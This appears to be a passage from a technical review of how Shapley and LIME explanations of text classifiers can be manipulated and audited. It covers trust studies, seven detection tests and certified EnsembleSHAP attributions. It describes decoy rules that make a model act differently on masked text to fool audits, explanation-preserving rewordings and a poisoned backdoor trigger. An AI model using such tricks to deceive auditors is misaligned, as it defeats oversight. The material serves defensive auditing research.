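Fan and colleagues showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote the explanations for both in the same range of styles. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they had based it on. Fan and colleagues call the difference between average trust in wrong answers and in right ones the trust miscalibration gap.

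Participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In these cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted wrong answers much less (4.47 against 5.76). Across all cases, right answers scored about 0.37 points higher, so people could tell the difference to some extent. In biology and medicine, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones (5.10 against 4.76), while in mathematics they trusted them much less (3.95 against 4.98).

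The researchers discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand, so an attacker who skips that step might be less persuasive. Every answer came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much of the trust in wrong answers came from the explanations.

Palod and colleagues recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates, including one group that got no explanations. The participants knew some science but usually not enough to solve the problems, which came from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

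| What people saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The text the model wrote while working out the answer | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The case for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. This is the most encouraging result in either study, but it is uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points is about one standard error. Even the 11-point difference between the one-sided and two-sided cases could be due to chance.

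Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the model's working and the one-sided case significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. The one-sided case slightly raised acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right answers much more.

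The study's question about helpfulness is closer to the problem with Shapley charts. Participants rated the one-sided case as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the model's own working. A different model had written the one-sided case afterwards, knowing only which answer to defend, so it couldn't describe how the first model reached the answer. Participants were rating the case as helpful because it was plausible.

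It is hard to say whether charts would have the same effect. A chart contains no argument that the answer is right, so it may persuade less. But the most persuasive style in the study by Fan and colleagues combined statistics or citations with a neutral tone and visual emphasis, and a bar chart of numbers has much in common with that. Another style listed the factors behind an answer, such as a client's age and income, much as a chart does. In business, history, law and mathematics, people trusted it more than a plain statement of the answer.

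### When an explanation can still support trust

Some researchers think explanations can be useful even when their faithfulness is doubtful. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that people should treat a language model's explanations of its own answers as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of its reasoning. For example, a doctor could read the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide. The paper adds that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so its position depends on someone evaluating the arguments.

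The recruiter can use a Shapley chart as a list of words to delete before running the model again. An inaccurate chart would then mostly waste time. But a model that recognises altered texts can defeat this check, and the check's result applies only to the CV tested.

Warning readers that charts can mislead takes less work than checking the charts, and for some uses it may be enough. If a writer uses a chart to choose which words of an advert to rephrase, a wrong chart wastes a few minutes. Fan and colleagues propose warnings for subjects in which people are easily misled, but they didn't test them. In an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, cited by Palod and colleagues, several measures against excessive reliance on language models made people rely less on wrong advice but didn't make their reliance more appropriate overall.

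A general warning about manipulated explanations doesn't identify which ones are wrong, so it may make readers reject right decisions along with wrong ones. Suppose a reader sees 100 decisions, of which 10 are wrong, and accepts 90% of both kinds, or 81 right decisions and 9 wrong ones. If a warning lowers acceptance to 60% for both kinds, the reader accepts 54 right decisions and 6 wrong ones. The warning has prevented 3 errors and caused 27 needless rejections. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than nine times as much harm as a needless rejection, which might be true of a medical diagnosis but probably not of sorting customer emails.

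An experiment with actual Shapley charts could largely settle how manipulated explanations affect trust in a model. Recruiters or auditors would judge the decisions of a text classifier that makes errors at a realistic rate, with some of the charts manipulated. One group would see no chart, and the others would see the chart alone, the chart with a warning, or the chart with the result of deleting its top words from the text. The experimenters would count accepted right and wrong decisions separately, over far more than 100 judgements per group. They would also ask participants to predict the model's decisions on new texts, because trust in a model is mostly about its future decisions. If the warning worked as well as the deletion result, there would be little reason to run the deletion check. If people who saw the chart alone accepted more wrong decisions than people who saw no chart, it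 would be better not to show the chart.

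## Tests that expose a misleading explanation

Seven tests together cover most of the manipulations described so far. One of them deletes a chart's top words and runs the model again. The quickest tests check one chart, and the slowest search for a text whose chart would mislead a reader. The compute they need depends mostly on B, the number of model runs that one explanation takes. For a 20-token text and 25 random orderings, B is about 500.

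### Measuring the distance between two explanations

Most of the tests compare two rankings of the same n tokens. Three measures are common, and each equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

Rank correlation depends on how far each token moved. If token i moved by $m_i$ places, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i m_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

and equals −1 when the ranking has reversed. Top-k overlap ignores order and compares only which tokens are in the first k places of the two rankings, $A_k$ and $B_k$:

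$$J_k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}$$

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) combines the agreement at every depth and gives the top of the list more weight:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}p^{\ell-1}\,\frac{|A_\ell\cap B_\ell|}{\ell}+p^{n}$$

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more of the weight on the first few places.

Suppose the words in the text "a dull slow flat film" have attributions towards "unfavourable" of 1.02 for "dull", 1.00 for "slow", 0.50 for "flat", 0.30 for "film" and 0.10 for "a". The table compares this explanation with two altered versions, one that swaps the values of "dull" and "slow" and one that swaps those of "flat" and "a".

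| Measure | "Dull" and "slow" exchanged | "Flat" and "a" exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 0.50 |
| RBO, p = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Straight-line distance between the values (0 if identical) | 0.03 | 0.57 |

Rank correlation, top-3 overlap and the distance between the values make the first change look smaller than the second, while top-1 overlap and rank-biased overlap (RBO) make the second look smaller. Someone who reads only the top word needs top-1 overlap, and RBO is better for someone who reads a short list. The analyst should choose the measure before running any test, because once the results are in it is easy to pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

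Similarity measures disagree as much on real explanations. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* gives the example of a patient's complaint in which "lot" became "lots" and "vomit" became "puked". The similarity between the LIME explanations before and after was 0.75 by RBO with p = 0.5, 0.72 by overlap and 0.10 by a measure that the paper calls Kendall's. The paper's formula for that measure counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, whereas Kendall's actual statistic counts pairs of words whose order has reversed. Under the paper's formula, moving one word up can change the positions of many others, which probably explains why nearly every attack seemed to succeed.

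Replacing words also distorts the comparison, because a replaced word such as "vomit" can't appear in the new list. When the same study counted synonyms as partial matches, the attack success rate on symptom descriptions fell from 98% to 8%, measured by overlap with a 50% threshold.

### Test 1: repeat the explanation

Run the explainer R times on the unchanged text with different random seeds. The noise floor is the average distance D between two runs:

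$$F=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}D\bigl(\phi^{(r)},\phi^{(s)}\bigr)$$

D can be 1 minus any of the similarity measures above. Five runs give ten pairs and require 5B, or 2,500, model runs. With so few pairs, it is safer to treat a later difference as real only if it exceeds the largest of the ten distances, not just their average.

Hwang and colleagues compared repeated SHAP runs on tabular data. On a dataset of borrowers, two runs on the same neural network and the same person gave different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. They also counted how often the difference between two runs exceeded a reference level taken from randomly generated explanations. The distance between the SHAP values almost never exceeded that level, but the difference in the top three features did in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method. They think this happened because the features'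 SHAP values were close together, so small changes reordered them. *Shapley in Context* found the same pattern with text and a commercial chatbot. Ranks were very stable when the average attributions were well separated and moved a little when they were close.

Rerunning the explanation with new random seeds exposes a chart that someone got by trying seeds until a harmless one appeared, because the new runs won't reproduce it. The test misses every manipulation that gives the same wrong chart each time. Hwang and colleagues give an example of consistent but inaccurate explanations without an attacker. K-Means sampling, which replaces the background data with a few cluster centres, varied much less between runs, but on the borrower data 78% to 90% of its top-three lists differed from those computed with the full background by more than the reference level. For the decision tree model, the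 figure was 89%, compared with 6% for plain random sampling.

### Test 2: change the removal method

Compute the explanation again with a different way of representing missing tokens, such as deletion instead of masks, and check whether

$$D\bigl(\phi^{\text{mask}},\phi^{\text{delete}}\bigr)>F$$

This takes another 500 runs, or 2,500 if the analyst also measures the second method's noise. The test exposes models that detect one kind of altered text, and fixed fillers that the model doesn't treat as neutral. It misses models that detect both kinds, and it can't reveal when the Shapley rule itself splits credit among tokens, as it does with the six copies of "leadership".

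If the two charts differ, at least one is a poor guide, but the test doesn't show which. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that both explanations use the same score and units, then comparing their value functions, then measuring each explanation's sampling error against a run with a larger sampling budget. A difference counts as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

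One way to choose between the charts is to check which kinds of altered text the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness. The attributions must predict the effects of a set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on the altered texts that those interventions produce. Under this definition, a mask-based explanation can't be faithful if the model wasn't trained on masked text. That seems too strict for auditing, since few chatbots would qualify for any removal method, but such training is a sensible reason to trust one chart over another. Schoenegger and colleagues tried several removal methods on their three text detectors and found none that worked equally well for all of them.

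### Test 3: delete the top tokens, then keep only the top tokens

Let $T_k$ be the k tokens that the explanation ranks highest and f the score of a text. The deletion test and its converse compute

$$C_k=f(x)-f(x\setminus T_k),\qquad K_k=f(x)-f(T_k)$$

If the ranking is good, the score should fall a lot when the top tokens are removed (large $C_k$) and barely fall when only those tokens are kept (small $K_k$). Researchers call $C_k$ comprehensiveness and $K_k$ sufficiency. The names are easy to confuse, so a report should include the formula. For example, *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) describes sufficiency in words as removing the top tokens, although its formula keeps only them.

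One variant, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), counts changed labels instead of lost points, averages over all values of k, and removes the same number of random tokens as a baseline. Another, in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), applies both tests to KernelSHAP and LIME with the top 10% to 50% of tokens. For a single text, five values of k take ten runs, and ten random sets of each size add 100 more, so this takes the least computation of the seven tests.

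A deletion test exposes rankings that are mostly noise and charts that someone edited after the calculation. It can also wrongly pass an explanation when the input contains a planted phrase whose effects cancel, or when the model has a special rule for masked text and both the explainer and the test use masks.

A broader version removes random sets of tokens and compares each change in the score with the change that the chart predicts. In Sarpong and Commey's survey it appears under the name infidelity:

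$$I=\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\bigl(f(x)-f(x\setminus S)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

According to the chart for the CV with six copies of "leadership", removing three copies should lower the score by 3 points. The score doesn't change, so that set contributes a squared error of 9. Removing all six lowers the score by 6 points, as predicted. Even exact Shapley values have such errors whenever tokens depend on each other, so a positive result does not prove manipulation.

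Some recent metrics compare explainers by deleting tokens at random, keeping each token with a probability equal to its attribution, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that an explainer with higher average scores then keeps more of the text and may look better for that reason alone. Suppose one explainer gives three tokens 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the tokens the same way, but the first keeps 60% of them on average and the second 42%. Huang and Chan raise every score to a power chosen so that both explainers keep the same share. In this example, squaring the first explainer's scores makes the two lists identical.

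The paper tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with a range of explainers, mostly based on gradients or attention. Its own gradient method did well when the test removed important tokens, but no method dominated when the test kept them. An explainer that finds everything the model used may therefore be poor at finding the shortest text that would be enough to produce the same output.

### Test 4: score tokens in groups

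Treat a set G of tokens as a single player, recompute the Shapley values, and compare the group's rank with the ranks of its members. Then remove the whole group:

$$\Delta_G=f(x)-f(x\setminus G)$$

A grouped explanation needs fewer runs than B because its game has fewer players. Finding the groups takes more work. For 20 tokens, the pairwise formula from the section on answer-changing inputs needs one run on the empty text, 20 on single tokens and 190 on pairs, for a total of 211.

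This test catches credit that is split among copies, paraphrases or pieces of a word. It misses groups that the analyst doesn't think to form, and sets of three or more tokens that matter only together, since no pair of them has an effect. Because the choice of groups can change the ranking, the analyst should fix the grouping rule before looking at the chart.

### Test 5: plant tokens that are known to matter

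The previous tests have no correct answer to compare with. In a planted-token test, the analyst inserts a set P of tokens that cause the output and measures how many of them the explanation puts in its top k:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|T_k\cap P|}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|T_k\cap P|}{|P|}$$

The two are equal when k is the number of planted tokens.

A test that uses planted tokens must first establish that those tokens really cause the model's predictions. To do this, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial tokens into real texts, set the labels by a rule about those tokens, and added the results to the training data, increasing its size by 20%. They then trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data. On new texts whose label depended only on the planted tokens, the first model was right at least 99.7% of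 the time and the second was right 50% of the time, which is chance, so only the planted tokens could explain the difference.

Bastings and colleagues planted tokens in text and used three rules to set the label. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In another, a token decides it only if a second token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides it, and neither has any effect alone. A Shapley explainer should split the credit for such an ordered pair equally. They tested gradient methods and LIME, not Shapley values, on BERT and an older kind of network, and found that some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple rules. Besides precision, they reported how far down the ranking one has to read to find every planted token.

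*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews. A name usually spans several tokens, so the study scored each name by either the sum or the maximum of its tokens' scores. It then compared planted names with those of random actors by dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by their pooled standard deviation. This measure needs no cutoff score for detection.

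An auditor who can't train the model can insert a word into ordinary texts, keep the texts in which the answer changes, and check whether the Shapley explanations of those texts give the word high credit. This takes about 50,000 model runs for 100 texts. The evidence that the word mattered comes from complete texts, so it holds even if the model behaves differently on masked text. But the auditor has to guess which words to insert, and a good result for one strong, isolated word is weak evidence about texts in which many weak clues add up.

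Schoenegger and colleagues used a weaker version that needs no planted words. They joined sentences from human- and machine-written documents and counted an explanation as successful if its top-ranked token came from a sentence of the class the detector predicted. SHAP succeeded for 69% of texts, LIME for 55% and random attributions for 57%. The test assumes that the machine-written sentences cause a "machine" prediction, which will usually but not always be true.

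### Test 6: search for the worst change that keeps the answer

In this test, the analyst runs the prediction-preserving attack described earlier. Let $W_m$ be the largest distance D from the original explanation that the search finds when it replaces m words with synonyms. The analyst also replaces m words at random many times and takes the average distance, $A_m$. The difference $A_m-F$ measures how much ordinary rewording changes the explanation, and $W_m-A_m$ measures how much more a deliberate attack changes it. Without $A_m$ and F, the analyst would attribute the effects of sampling noise and ordinary rewording to the attack.

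The search gives only a lower limit on the worst case, and a weaker search can understate the worst case by more. Burger and colleagues found that the ranks of the top words changed by an average of 3.51 when they chose both the words and the replacements at random, 4.63 when they chose the best replacement for each randomly picked word, and 6.11 when they also picked the words in a deliberate order. A supplier could make an explanation look stable by searching badly, so the report should state the search method and its budget.

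This test takes a lot of computation, since trying ten synonyms for each of 20 words means 200 explanations, or about 100,000 model runs. Burger and colleagues' search took about 519 seconds per symptom description with a BERT classifier and LIME. The analyst can reduce sampling noise in the comparison by using the same random subsets of word positions before and after each replacement.

A large $W_m$ means that whoever writes a text can choose which words the chart highlights. It doesn't show that either chart is wrong, and checking that requires a deletion test on the reworded text. The search also doesn't test for false answers, because it discards every rewording that changes the answer.

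### Test 7: search for a changed answer with the same explanation

The analyst runs the explanation-preserving attack, looking for the rewording that changes the answer and moves the explanation by the smallest distance D. The explanations of the original and reworded texts must be for the same class. A reader would miss the attack if D is below the noise floor or if none of the changed words appears in the top k. The analyst reports the share of all tested texts where the answer changes and a reader would miss the attack.

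This search can take far fewer runs than the previous one, because checking whether a rewording changes the answer takes one run, and only the rewordings that change it need an explanation. If ten of 200 candidates change the answer, the total is about 5,200 runs.

The closest published experiment had no attacker. Schoenegger and colleagues cut words from the end of a document and had a small language model write a new ending, repeating this until the detector changed its answer. They discarded cases where they had to replace more than half of the document. Since the beginning stayed the same, the new ending must have changed the answer. SHAP gave the new ending more average credit than the shared beginning in 77% of cases, LIME in 59% and random attributions in 50%. SHAP therefore missed the changed part in nearly a quarter of cases without an attacker, and it would have to fail clearly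 more often under attack before one could blame the attacker.

### The tests on three manipulated cases

The table applies the tests to the two-word review with synonyms, the CV with six copies of "leadership", and the model that applies a decoy rule to masked text. A review is favourable if it scores above 0, and a CV leads to an invitation if it scores above 4. The third model rejects the applicant at a score of 4. The values are exact. In the first two cases, the model treats a mask as a missing word.

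| Test | Synonym swap | Six copies | Decoy rule for masked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| 2. Second removal method | Same chart | Same chart | Top token changes from h to z |
| 3a. Delete the top token | Score falls from 4 to 1, as the chart predicts; label stays | Score falls from 8 to 6; invitation stands | Masking h lifts the rejection and confirms the false chart; deleting h leaves the rejection |
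| 3b. Keep only the top token | Score 3; label stays | Score 2; no invitation | Rejected if z is masked; not rejected if z is deleted |
| 4. Group tokens | The two words act independently | The copies get 6 and "punctual" gets 2 | With masks, the two tokens seem to act independently |
| 5. Plant tokens | A strong planted word ranks first | One planted copy ranks first; with six, "punctual" does | Adding z to a complete text raises the score from 0 to 4, but z gets no credit |
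| 6. Worst change, same answer | Ranking reverses | Replacing one copy leaves "punctual" first | Replacing h keeps the rejection, but the credit splits into 2 and 2 |
| 7. New answer, same explanation | Impossible, since the values must move by at least 2.83 | Replacing six neutral words with "leadership" brings an invitation; "punctual" stays first | Replacing z lifts the rejection; h stays first |

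The explanation of the reworded review passes every test except the sixth, as it should, because it is accurate for the text the model received.

The six copies pass the first two tests. Both halves of the third raise the alarm, and grouping the copies finds the cause.

The test results for the model with the decoy rule depend on how the auditor removes words. If the auditor masked them in every test, the false explanation would look consistent and confirmed until the planted-token test exposed it.

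An analyst with access to the model can complete the first four tests on a 20-token text with about 5,500 model runs, which take about nine minutes at ten runs a second. One full search for the worst rewording would take nearly three hours. So it seems reasonable to use the first four tests on any chart that someone will act on, and to save the rest for approving a system before it is used.

### Three ways to misread the results

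A deletion test needs a random baseline, because removing words makes text unnatural, and this can affect a model more than the loss of the words themselves. Schoenegger and colleagues took documents that their detectors had classified correctly and masked the ten tokens that SHAP ranked highest. Accuracy fell by 50.4 percentage points, but masking ten random tokens lowered it by 51.2 points, so the first drop is not evidence for SHAP's ranking. They had warned that a detector might use missing words as a sign of whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

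Herrewijnen and colleagues describe two complications with language models. A model may have learned the answer in training, so it can give the same answer after the relevant words are removed. Altered text can also make the model refuse to answer, and a refusal looks like a large effect. An analyst should read some of the answers to the altered prompts instead of relying on the scores alone.

Retraining avoids the problem of unnatural text. In a method called ROAR, researchers remove each text's top-ranked tokens, train a new model on the shortened texts, and check whether its accuracy falls more than after random removal. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. But it doesn't suit an audit, because it examines a new model that would lack the supplier's hidden second rule.

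People also misread agreement between explainers. When both remove words by masking them, LIME and SHAP agree about the model with the decoy rule, and both are wrong. Their agreement would be better evidence if they removed words in different ways. Disagreement is also weak evidence because it is so common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Tests of faithfulness can disagree too. In another study they cite, the explainer that did best on one measure often did worst on another.

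Finally, an average can hide the cases that matter. Suppose an analyst rewords 100 texts, and the ranking stays the same for 97 but reverses completely for three. The average rank correlation is still 0.94, but those three texts could be the ones an attacker wrote. Burger and colleagues found that some documents were much easier to manipulate than others. It is better to report the share of texts whose rankings changed by more than the noise floor, along with the largest change. Hwang and colleagues report shares instead of average distances for their repeated runs.

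### What to report with an explanation

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a checklist of ten things that any study using attributions should state. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Their worked examples are a credit model and an image classifier, so the last column of this table shows the checklist filled in for the CV with six copies.

| | What to state | For the CV |
|---|---|---|
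| 1 | The model and the score | Screening model, with its version; score for "invite", threshold 4 |
| 2 | The units, and how the chart displays them | Single words, repeated words kept separate, signed values |
| 3 | The comparison point | An empty CV, which scores 0 |
| 4 | The value function | Score after deletion of the missing words |
| 5 | The sampling method | All 128 subsets of the seven words |
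| 6 | The properties that hold | All four Shapley properties |
| 7 | The budget, seeds and uncertainty | Exact values, identical in five runs |
| 8 | A sanity check | Whether the chart changes when the model's weights are replaced with random ones |
| 9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Deleting the top word: 8 to 6, decision unchanged; replacing one copy: same top word |
| 10 | Known ways to fail in this setting | Copies share credit; as one group they get 6 |

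The eighth item tests whether an explanation changes when random numbers replace the model's weights. If it barely changes, it can't be describing what the model learned. An explanation can pass this check and still be misleading. Sarpong and Commey collected published results of the check for many explainers, but their entry for KernelSHAP is blank.

Someone could fill in the first seven items truthfully for this CV and still present a misleading chart with "punctual" at the top. Only the last two items reveal the problem, so they should never be cut to save space. Each number in the ninth item needs a random baseline and the noise floor next to it.

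The checklist lists adversarial manipulation among the known failures of attribution methods, but no item asks who was in a position to manipulate this one. For an explanation that someone might want to falsify, a report should also state:

- who wrote the text, and who supplied the model, the explanation software and any background data;
- which parts of the prompt the explainer never removed;
- how many explanations the analyst computed before choosing the one shown;
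- the worst result of each search, with the number of rewordings tried.

The number of rewordings matters because "no successful attack found" means something different after 20 attempts than after 20,000.

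## Attributions that come with a guarantee

If every word of a 20-word text has ten synonyms, an attacker can replace up to three words in about 1.16 million ways, so a search of 20,000 rewordings leaves more than 98% of them untried. A certificate is a proof that covers every allowed rewording. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that defences against known attacks lead to an arms race, whereas a certificate holds however the attacker picks the words.

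Most certificates for text, like the one in *S-GBT*, cover only the model's answer. CluCERT runs a language model on many versions of a text with random words swapped for similar ones and takes a majority vote. The vote provably can't change unless the attacker alters more than a certain number of words. *AdaptDel* (2025) gives a similar guarantee against edits that also insert or delete words.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that checking a model's answers on test data can't certify its explanations. Suppose two spam filters differ only in that one reacts strongly to a word that never occurs in the test data. Their accuracy and confidence on that data are identical, so no check based on those results can tell them apart, yet they will disagree once the word appears in real mail. The paper's remedy is to inspect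 the model's internals, such as its gradients. Shapley values computed by deleting or masking words in the test data wouldn't reveal the difference, because the word would never appear.

### A vote among partial texts

Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove something about the moment when such a word does appear and changes the answer. To do so, they replace the model with a vote. The original classifier, called the base model, sees only partial texts:

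1. Draw N random subsets of k words from the text's d words and mask the rest.
2. Run the base model on each partial text and record its label.
3. Return the most common label as the answer.
4. For each word, find the share of the subsets containing it that voted for the answer, and divide by d.

The fourth step gives the word's score:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\bigl(h(z)=\hat y \,\big|\, i\in z\bigr)$$

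Here z is a random subset of k words, h(z) is the base model's label for it, and ŷ is the winning label. The scores add up to the winning label's share of the vote, because the formula divides each vote for that label equally among the k words in the subset. The explanation reuses the votes, so it needs no extra model runs and takes about 0.03 seconds.

A decoy rule for masked text doesn't help hide a discriminatory rule here. The vote over masked texts also decides the real cases, so the decoy rule would replace the discriminatory one. This holds only if whoever relies on the explanation also runs the vote and acts on its result.

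### The same order as Shapley values, for a different model

Suppose the text is "a dull slow spy film", k is 2, and the base model votes "unfavourable" whenever its input contains "dull" or "slow". Seven of the ten possible word pairs contain at least one of those words, so "unfavourable" wins with 70% of the vote.

| Word | EnsembleSHAP score | Shapley value for the vote share | Shapley value for the base model |
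|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.50 |
| slow | 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.50 |
| a, spy, film (each) | 0.10 | −0.104 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 |

In the third column, v(S) is the share of pairs within S that vote "unfavourable". A set of fewer than k words has no votes, so Wang and Jia give it the value of a random guess, which is 0.5 with two labels.

The EnsembleSHAP paper claims that the method always ranks words in the same order as the Shapley values in that column. This is correct because Shapley values are linear. The vote share is a sum with one term for each subset of k words, and each term gives one fixed amount to every word in its subset and a smaller fixed amount to every other word. A word's Shapley value therefore depends only on how many of the subsets containing it voted for the winner, which is what EnsembleSHAP counts.

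The claim doesn't extend to the base model's own Shapley values. If the base model reacted only when three particular words appeared together and k were 2, no subset could trigger the reaction, so the three words would score no higher than the rest. Those scores would be accurate for the ensemble, which can't react to those words either, but wrong for the base model.

EnsembleSHAP also violates the null-player property. The base model ignores "film", yet "film" gets half as much credit as "dull", and if the base model gave every subset the same label, every word would get 1/d. Wang and Jia accept this because people usually care more about how words rank than about the size of their scores. That is reasonable for a ranked list but not for a bar chart, where "film" would seem to have supported the verdict. Subtracting the average score, 0.14 here, would help, leaving "dull" at 0.06 and "film"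 at −0.04.

Voting also handles the case where a repeated word hid the reason for an invitation. Suppose a 100-word CV contains six copies of "leadership", the base model invites anyone whose partial CV contains at least one copy, and each subset keeps 20 words. The model votes to invite on every subset containing a given copy, but on only 73% of those containing "punctual", so all six copies rank above "punctual". Because each subset omits most of the text, a copy is often the only one left and gets credit it would otherwise share with the others.

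### What the certificate promises

To change the ensemble's answer, an attacker has to change the votes of enough subsets, and can only change the votes of subsets that contain an altered word. Those changed votes raise the altered words' scores for the new answer.

Suppose a 20-word text has a 60–40 vote, each subset keeps four words, and the attacker alters one word. To change the answer, the attack must switch the votes of at least 10% of all subsets, and it can only switch subsets that contain the altered word. These make up 20% of all subsets. If the losing votes were spread evenly, 40% of the subsets containing the altered word already favoured the other answer, and at least 90% must favour it after the attack. An unaltered word shares only about 16% of its subsets with the altered word, so the share of its subsets favouring the new answer can rise from 40% to at most 56%. The altered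 word must therefore rank first in the explanation of the new answer.

Wang and Jia turn this argument into a number, the certified detection size. It is the largest r for which the following holds: whichever words the attacker alters, up to T of them, if the answer changes then at least r of the altered words are among the e top-ranked words for the new answer. Their theorem guarantees r if

$$\frac{1}{T-r+1}\Bigl[\frac{\Delta}{2k}-\frac{r-1}{d}+A\Bigr]\;\ge\; b+\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\binom{d-1-T}{k-1}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

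Δ is the winner's lead in the original vote. A is the sum of the T − r + 1 lowest of the words' original scores for the new answer, and b is the (e − r + 1)-th highest of those scores. The left side is the lowest possible score of the highest-scoring altered word not on the list, and the right side is the highest possible score of the lowest-scoring unaltered word on the list. A second inequality, which considers the unaltered words together, can also establish the guarantee.

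The table applies the theorem to the 20-word text with a list of five words, assuming exact votes and evenly spread scores.

| Words altered | Original vote 60–40 | Original vote 75–25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The altered word is on the list | The answer can't change |
| 2 | No guarantee | At least one of the two is on the list |
| 3 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker alters more words, because the altered words can share the rise in score and unaltered words appear alongside altered ones more often. A large original lead and a small k relative to d strengthen it. Uneven scores weaken it because the attacker can alter the words that score lowest for the new answer.

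Several conditions apply:

- The attacker alters at most T words and leaves the text's length unchanged. Inserted words fall outside the theorem.
- The answer does change. The theorem says nothing about an attack that changes only the explanation.
- The system decides by this kind of vote, and the explanation uses EnsembleSHAP scores for the new answer.
- The votes on the original text come from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, 99% in the experiments. The proof uses exact scores for the altered text, whereas a reader would see sampled ones.

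The formula also requires the original text's votes and scores, so a recruiter who receives only the altered CV can't compute its certificate. The screening system's operator can compute certificates for a sample of trustworthy CVs and report how many would be protected. This helps in deciding whether to approve the system but doesn't settle a dispute about one CV.

### How many altered words the certificate catches

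For text, Wang and Jia plot the certified detection rate (the certified detection size divided by T) but don't state the values. The rate falls as T grows and rises with a longer list, more sampled subsets or more masking. They give values for images, where the units are square patches, each subset keeps 5% of the patches, and the explanation lists the top 5%.

| Image dataset | Ensemble's accuracy | 1 altered patch | 3 altered patches | 5 altered patches |
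|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| ImageNette | 94% | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

These averages appear to include images whose answer the attacker could not change. A single patch is in only 5% of subsets, so altering it can overturn a lead of at most ten percentage points, and the formula gives the maximum score to any image with a larger lead. A rate of 0.90 therefore includes cases where the vote itself stops the attack, and doesn't mean that the explanation exposes 90% of successful attacks. An operator may be content whether the vote stops an attack or the explanation exposes it, but a separate rate for images whose answer an attacker can change would better measure the explanation.

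Real attacks on text can also alter more words than a strong certificate covers. Wang and Jia attacked their own ensembles with TextFooler, the word-replacement attack that ignores explanations. It succeeded on 92% of short film-review sentences (altering 2.5 words on average), 56% of long film reviews (14.3 words) and 87.5% of news items (11.0 words). When they studied how sampling and masking affect the certified rate for text, they considered one to three altered words.

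### How the explanations did against real attacks

Wang and Jia used these successful attacks to test how well the explanations work without a guarantee. They fine-tuned BERT on masked texts, masked 80% of the words in each partial text and drew 1,000 subsets for each of 200 test texts per dataset. Besides TextFooler, they tried a backdoor attack, in which they poisoned 10% of the training texts with a meaningless trigger word and then inserted it three times into each test text. For texts where the attack worked, the table gives the share of altered or inserted words that appeared in the explanation's top ten.

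| Attack | Texts | Shapley values | EnsembleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Film-review sentences | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Backdoor | Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.608 | 0.932 |
| Backdoor | News items | 0.936 | 0.983 |
| TextFooler | Film-review sentences | 0.864 | 0.842 |
| TextFooler | Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.243 | 0.294 |
| TextFooler | News items | 0.523 | 0.529 |

EnsembleSHAP was far ahead only for backdoor words in long reviews, and its lead there was even larger with a list of five words, at 0.892 against 0.491. The scores for TextFooler on long reviews are low partly because a list of ten words can't include all 14 altered words.

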